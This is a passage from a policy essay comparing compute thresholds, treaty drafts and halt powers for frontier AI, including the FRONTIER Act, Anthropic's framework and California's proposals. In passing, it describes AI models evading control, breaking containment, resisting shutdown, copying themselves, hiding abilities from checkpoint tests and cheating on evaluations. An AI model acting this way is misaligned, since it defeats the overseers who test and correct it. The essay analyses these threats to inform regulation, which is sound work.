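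Scher and colleagues want the technical body to test models from the middle band partly to find out whether AI is still progressing despite the research limits. If models trained with 10^23 FLOP became unexpectedly capable, the technical body could lower the ban's threshold before anyone trained a dangerous model with 10^24. Monitoring could be useful in this way even though it is unlikely to stop a superintelligence that does harm as soon as it runs.

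### When a false alarm leads to an attack

A mistake about the ban could have much more serious consequences than a lost training run. Under the draft, countries must assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence. They could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber sabotage or military strikes on the chips. Countries that never joined the agreement could face the same responses.

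The draft has some safeguards against error. A country accused of a violation has five days to explain itself, any attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards. In an emergency, though, a government could attack first. Inspectors could check the facts at declared sites, but suspicion would fall mostly on undeclared ones, where intelligence services would have to judge from power use, heat and equipment purchases. A secret military computer that simulates weapons might look much like one that trains a language model.

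The earlier calculation measured the harm of a false alarm by the value of the harmless run that the regulator blocked. For a treaty enforced by strikes, it should also include the chance of attacking the wrong building and starting a war. Scher and colleagues would reply that a missed superintelligence could kill everyone, and on that view even a serious false alarm may be worth risking. But the risk of war is a reason to demand much better evidence for a strike than for refusing permission to train a model.

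### Other levels and other consequences

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier treaty draft, also has two thresholds. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as security rules, risk assessments and outside audits. One H100 could reach that level in about 12 days, under Scher and colleagues' assumptions. Above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, governments would ban AI systems until an international agency had compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

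Miotti's ban has the same threshold as MIRI's, but it forbids deploying, possessing or using a system above that threshold as well as developing one. When the draft appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 had already been trained with about 21 times the permitted compute, so on a literal reading its users would have had to stop using it. But the draft defines FLOP too narrowly, as operations on 32-bit numbers, whereas developers commonly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues avoid this loophole by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

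*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals, including a treaty drafted by Tolga Bilge. Under the treaty, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, so that would be the effective limit for private companies. Nobody could train a model above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A joint laboratory would let governments study larger models without a commercial race, but it would also concentrate the most capable AI in one institution.

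Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with a single compute threshold. The AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set its value. Public evaluators would examine models above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to their internal workings, and auditors would check the developer's security and management. Crossing the threshold would not by itself stop development, but if the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure that the developer paused. The treaty would not exempt an international laboratory.

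The proposal is unclear about what happens when the evidence is mixed. In one sentence, the institutes must be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the next, governments pause development if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the institutes. METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating was scored. For a model like this, the first rule might stop development while the second might let it continue.

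The table compares these proposals with the laws already in force.

| Proposal or law | Lower threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Ban (FLOP) | Who could allow a run above the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Compute Thresholds* | "Frontier", no number | Inspectors test the model during training and can pause the run | "Horizon", no number | A large majority of experts and every government |
| Miotti | 10^21 | Safeguards, risk assessments and audits | 10^24 | Nobody, until an agency lifts the moratorium |
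| Bilge's treaty | 10^23 | Only a joint international laboratory may train | 2.5 × 10^25 | Nobody |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Report, approval by two governments, monitoring and possible pause | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | The technical body, unless the United States or China objects |
| Scholefield and colleagues | One threshold, no number | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | None | – |
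| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation and other duties, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | None | – |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | Mainly published reports and incident reports | None | – |

MIRI's ban begins at a tenth of the European compute threshold for scrutiny and a hundredth of the American one. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, but a new run of that size would be illegal under MIRI's draft. A country therefore could not create a middle band of legal but scrutinized runs by adding MIRI's ban to the European rules. Apart from exempt runs, no new model could legally reach the European threshold, so it would apply mainly to models from before the agreement. To create a middle band, the country would have to scrutinize runs far smaller than it does now or set the ban well above 10^25 FLOP.

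Scher and colleagues point out that earlier treaties also set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of warships. The comparison suggests that governments can agree to such a limit, but training runs are much harder to count than battleships. Better training methods can also let a small run match the results of a larger one, a problem the naval treaty did not face because no improvement in shipbuilding could make a small boat as powerful as a battleship.

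### Which way the thresholds should move

Rising efficiency is a reason to lower both thresholds, and if it rises quickly, how often governments review them matters a great deal. Miotti's draft requires a conference in Geneva at least once a year. If efficiency rose sixteenfold in the year between two conferences, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP just before the second would produce a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier. At the same steady rate, efficiency would rise only about 26% between monthly reviews.

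Better knowledge of smaller models could also justify raising the screening threshold. If evaluators had tested a few hundred models between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP and found them all harmless, they could spend their time on larger ones.

The other is cheaper hardware. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, a run of 10^22 FLOP that costs $7,000 now will cost $1,750 in four years, and hobbyists will begin to need approval from two governments. Cheaper chips make a ban harder to enforce, but they don't make a run of a given size more dangerous, so they alone are not a reason to move the ban's threshold.

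These pressures could eliminate the middle band, in which training runs are legal but scrutinized. If governments cut MIRI's ban threshold by a factor of three each year to offset efficiency gains, and left the lower threshold at 10^22 FLOP to spare small developers, the two thresholds would meet after 4.2 years. To keep a middle band, governments would have to scrutinize ever smaller runs or slow the efficiency gains, which is another reason MIRI's scheme relies on limiting research.

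### Who moves them

The proposals differ on who can change the thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues would have the safety institutes set and revise the threshold, while in the EU the Commission can change it. Miotti would have the yearly conference review the ban and a future agency adjust both thresholds, but does not explain which would prevail if they disagreed.

Under MIRI's draft, the technical body proposes changes to the thresholds, and either the United States or China can veto them. The veto protects each country from an overcautious official and prevents either government from relaxing the ban alone, but it also lets either government block a reduction that would hurt its own companies. The other members can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote on the thresholds unless they join the Executive Council.

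In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, without asking the council. If researchers found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the head could lower the ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day. But the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and a single veto can restore the old threshold. A developer with the new method might only have to wait a month if a friendly government used its veto. If an emergency reduction instead stayed in force until both governments agreed to reverse it, a deadlock would leave the lower threshold in place.

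## Stopping a model for what it can do rather than for its compute

A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would stop a harmless run of 2 × 10^24 and allow a dangerous one of 9 × 10^23. The main alternative uses compute only to choose which models to examine, and stops a model only if tests or a risk estimate show it is dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic, a group of House members and California proposed rules of roughly this kind.

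### Separate jobs for compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter. Under their proposal, a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold must add safeguards or pause, and can go ahead once its safeguards are adequate. A compute ban would apply regardless of how good the safeguards were.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. For example, a rule might forbid the release of any model that raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for decisions, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine any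 decision.

They suggest using risk estimates to set capability thresholds. A regulator would first choose how much risk to accept, then trace the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and work back to the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high. Suppose a regulator accepts at most one additional successful biological attack per century from a model, and ten groups a year attempt one. If half of them can get around the model's safeguards, the model can add at most 0.2 percentage points to each such group's chance of success. If better safeguards let only 2% of the groups through, the limit rises to 5 percentage points.

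These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many groups would try. But the method shows why an ability can be acceptable in a well-guarded model and unacceptable in one that anybody can download. It also measures the risks from hacking and biological weapons on one scale, so a regulator is less likely to accidentally accept a far greater risk from one than from the other.

A company that sets its risk limit in advance will find it harder to decide after a bad result that the risk was acceptable, but it will also have a reason to produce low estimates of that risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, and they think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the thresholds.

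### Two models held back in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, including Fable 5, for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government was concerned about the models' hacking abilities, but it did not publish any threshold.

Later that month the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, as Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, reportedly made the decision, partly to give the government time to finish its testing framework.

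Hashim calls this a de facto licensing regime with no defined standards for when a model is safe to release, though he thinks it was good that the government acted at all. OpenAI could not know which test result would clear its model for release. Outsiders still can't tell whether either delay prevented an attack or was a false alarm, because there is no published standard to compare the models with.

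Customers had no standard to plan around either. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the government over the restrictions on Anthropic's models and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Mowshowitz argues that the improvised intervention permanently damaged relations with allies and the reliability of American technology. He would prefer a formal power to take a model down at once, with the company able to challenge the decision quickly in court.

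### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create such a power. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

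The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish a report when it deploys one. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed outside organisation to continuously assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill sets a qualitative risk threshold for this assessment, defining safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

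The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover every model above 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. The bill uses California's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

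In an emergency the Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, without warning the company first. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show that the evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

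If the Secretary does nothing, the order ends and the developer can continue, whereas a deadlock under MIRI's draft treaty leaves the training ban in place. But a company wrongly suspended by the Secretary's provisional order might wait 40 days for a decision, and no court could review that order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims.

Officials could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. The bill tells them to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but these are mainly a reason to lower the threshold. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a dangerous model that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about 5.6 × 10^24 in two years, and the Secretary could not use the emergency power against it. The power may already have large gaps, if Anthropic is right that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

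One provision does reach smaller models. An order against a model also covers modified versions of it and later models trained in substantial part on its output, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. A developer therefore could not get around a suspension by distilling the suspended model into a small one.

### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a lower compute threshold combined with a test of company size. The duties would apply to companies that develop models above 10^25 FLOP and have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Anthropic adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models come to need less compute.

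Covered companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with a proposal OpenAI published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator cannot block a deployment.

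Anthropic offers governments several ways to block unsafe models instead of choosing one. In the main version, an agency could act on four grounds:

- The company did not complete a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or not independent.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

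The agency could fine the company, forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. None of these remedies would stop a training run.

Under one optional safeguard, the agency could not block a model that the company and a well-qualified evaluator both judged safe, even if they were wrong and the agency's own experts disagreed.

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had privately given congressional offices a draft bill based on the framework. According to CNA's account of the report, the bill would let the government stop the release or use of a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's limits. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. This list omits automated research, the framework's fourth danger.

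Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending models. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

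### Whether the bar is too high

Mother Jones objects that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one used for fraud. Mowshowitz argues that the July hack of Hugging Face, which killed nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, would have triggered nothing under the draft.

This overstates the problem a little. The draft refers to a risk of great harm, so the government could act before the harm occurred, and a model that can break into one company may be able to do much worse to another. But officials would have to convince a judge that the worse attack was foreseeable and imminent, and the first break-in alone might not be enough evidence.

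Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. He said that the threshold came from California law and that it does not free companies from liability or limit the government's other tools for protecting the public. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should apply a meaningful standard to prevent abuse. He also accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and said it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk thresholds.

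According to Cimino, the draft already goes beyond the framework by letting a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model. It would also require companies to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which addresses part of the complaint about Hugging Face.

The power to stop a model could be abused. The administration that suspended Anthropic's models in June had banned the company from the Pentagon in February, and without a published standard nobody could check whether the two decisions were connected. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making the power hard to use. Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously but thinks the company put its business first. He notes that Anthropic compares the power to emergency rules for workplace and chemical safety, where mistakes rarely do permanent harm on the scale of losing control of AI.

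Anthropic's draft, as reported, and the FRONTIER Act both give numbers for how severe the harm must be, but describe how likely it must be only with words such as "foreseeable" and "imminent". The earlier formula, B / (M + B), gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If a wrongful suspension costs $100 million and a missed catastrophe $1 billion, a court that weighed only these costs should suspend the model once the chance of catastrophe passes 9%. If the court waited until catastrophe was more likely than not, it would be treating a wrongful suspension as just as bad as a missed catastrophe. For a model that might kill thousands, the chance that justifies suspension is far lower than 9%. Lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to 10 would therefore change little if judges read "imminent" to mean "almost certain".

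### California's proposed powers

Governor Newsom presented California's recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). According to UA.News, the recommendations would let state officials order an immediate halt if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would apply while a court reviewed it, but the developer could ask the court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and lift the order once the danger passed. The legislature would first have to create this power.

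Loss of control is a separate ground, so officials might be able to act against an escaped model without showing that it could kill 50 people. They would step in only if the developer failed or refused to contain the problem, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* (2026). Developers would prepare shutdown plans with their cloud providers, including ways to halt training and disable agents. Independent organisations would check regularly that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself elsewhere.

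The recommendations also cover recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Random Lengths News reports that the state would gain the power to cap it, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This would be a new kind of compute measure, since a company can devote a great deal of computing power to automated research without any single training run passing 10^26 FLOP.

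The FRONTIER Act could conflict with part of this plan. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the Act would prevent states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include shutdown orders.

| Proposal | Who or what it covers | Ground for a halt | Who decides | What can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
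| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce Secretary, with later court review | Development, deployment and internal use |
| Anthropic's framework | Large companies with models above 10^25 FLOP | Significant risk of catastrophe, or a faulty or missing evaluation | An agency, perhaps through a court | Deployment and use |
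| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier models; no compute figure reported | Same level of harm as the FRONTIER Act, from three listed sources | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Release and use, including internal use |
| California's recommendations | Large developers | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | State officials, with court review | Models in use, agents and training |

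### Harmless large models and dangerous small ones

False alarms do less harm when models are stopped for what they can do. A model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 could stay in use unless someone found evidence against it, while MIRI's treaty would forbid another training run with a hundredth of that compute. A company that lost its case under the FRONTIER Act could change its safeguards and apply for release, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

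In principle, this approach can also catch the model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that could shut down a hospital's computers. The federal proposals lose much of that advantage because they keep compute as a condition. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would not cover this model unless it was derived from one already under an order. Anthropic's framework would not cover the model's developer if the company had never trained a larger model.

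A law could instead use compute only to decide who must run routine tests, and let officials halt any model once they have strong evidence that it is dangerous. Small developers would face no extra paperwork, since officials could use this power only after an incident or a credible warning. Officials would learn about small models later than about large ones, but could still halt them.

All these proposals depend on tests whose results can change with the scoring rule, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The proposals also depend on who does the testing. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio. California's panel suggests that officials could assign evaluators to companies. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random, at least for high-stakes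 cases. Either way, the government would need enough experts of its own to recognise a poor evaluation.

### Harms that only a limit on training could prevent

Preventing many harms from misuse does not require a limit on training, because an order can block the release of a model that does badly in tests. Theft is harder to deal with. Al Bayan notes that even California's report concedes that it is difficult to disable models already running on independent servers. Strong security during training lowers the risk of theft without limiting the size of the run.

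Automated research is a harder case. If a model discovers a training method that needs a tenth of the compute, a court can suspend the model the next day, but the researchers will still know the method, and others may soon learn it. To prevent the discovery, a government would have to stop the model's training or forbid its use for research from the beginning. California's proposed cap would forbid that use without limiting training compute. Enforcing it would be hard, because a company might use the same AI system to fix ordinary software and to improve its training methods.

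To address harm that occurs during training, officials could limit training by capability, halting a run the first time tests of a checkpoint give alarming results. The FRONTIER Act might allow this, since its orders can cover development. But the Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so it is doubtful whether an order could stop a run before it passed that level.

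Checkpoint tests fail if the model hides its abilities, or if the first dangerous checkpoint can escape as soon as someone runs it. In either case, only a limit set in advance could prevent the harm, and for now that means a limit on compute or on research into new methods. A compute limit would also have to be lower than the amount needed to train a dangerous model. If a model able to escape every control took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a ban at 10^26 FLOP would not prevent it, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would not cover it either.
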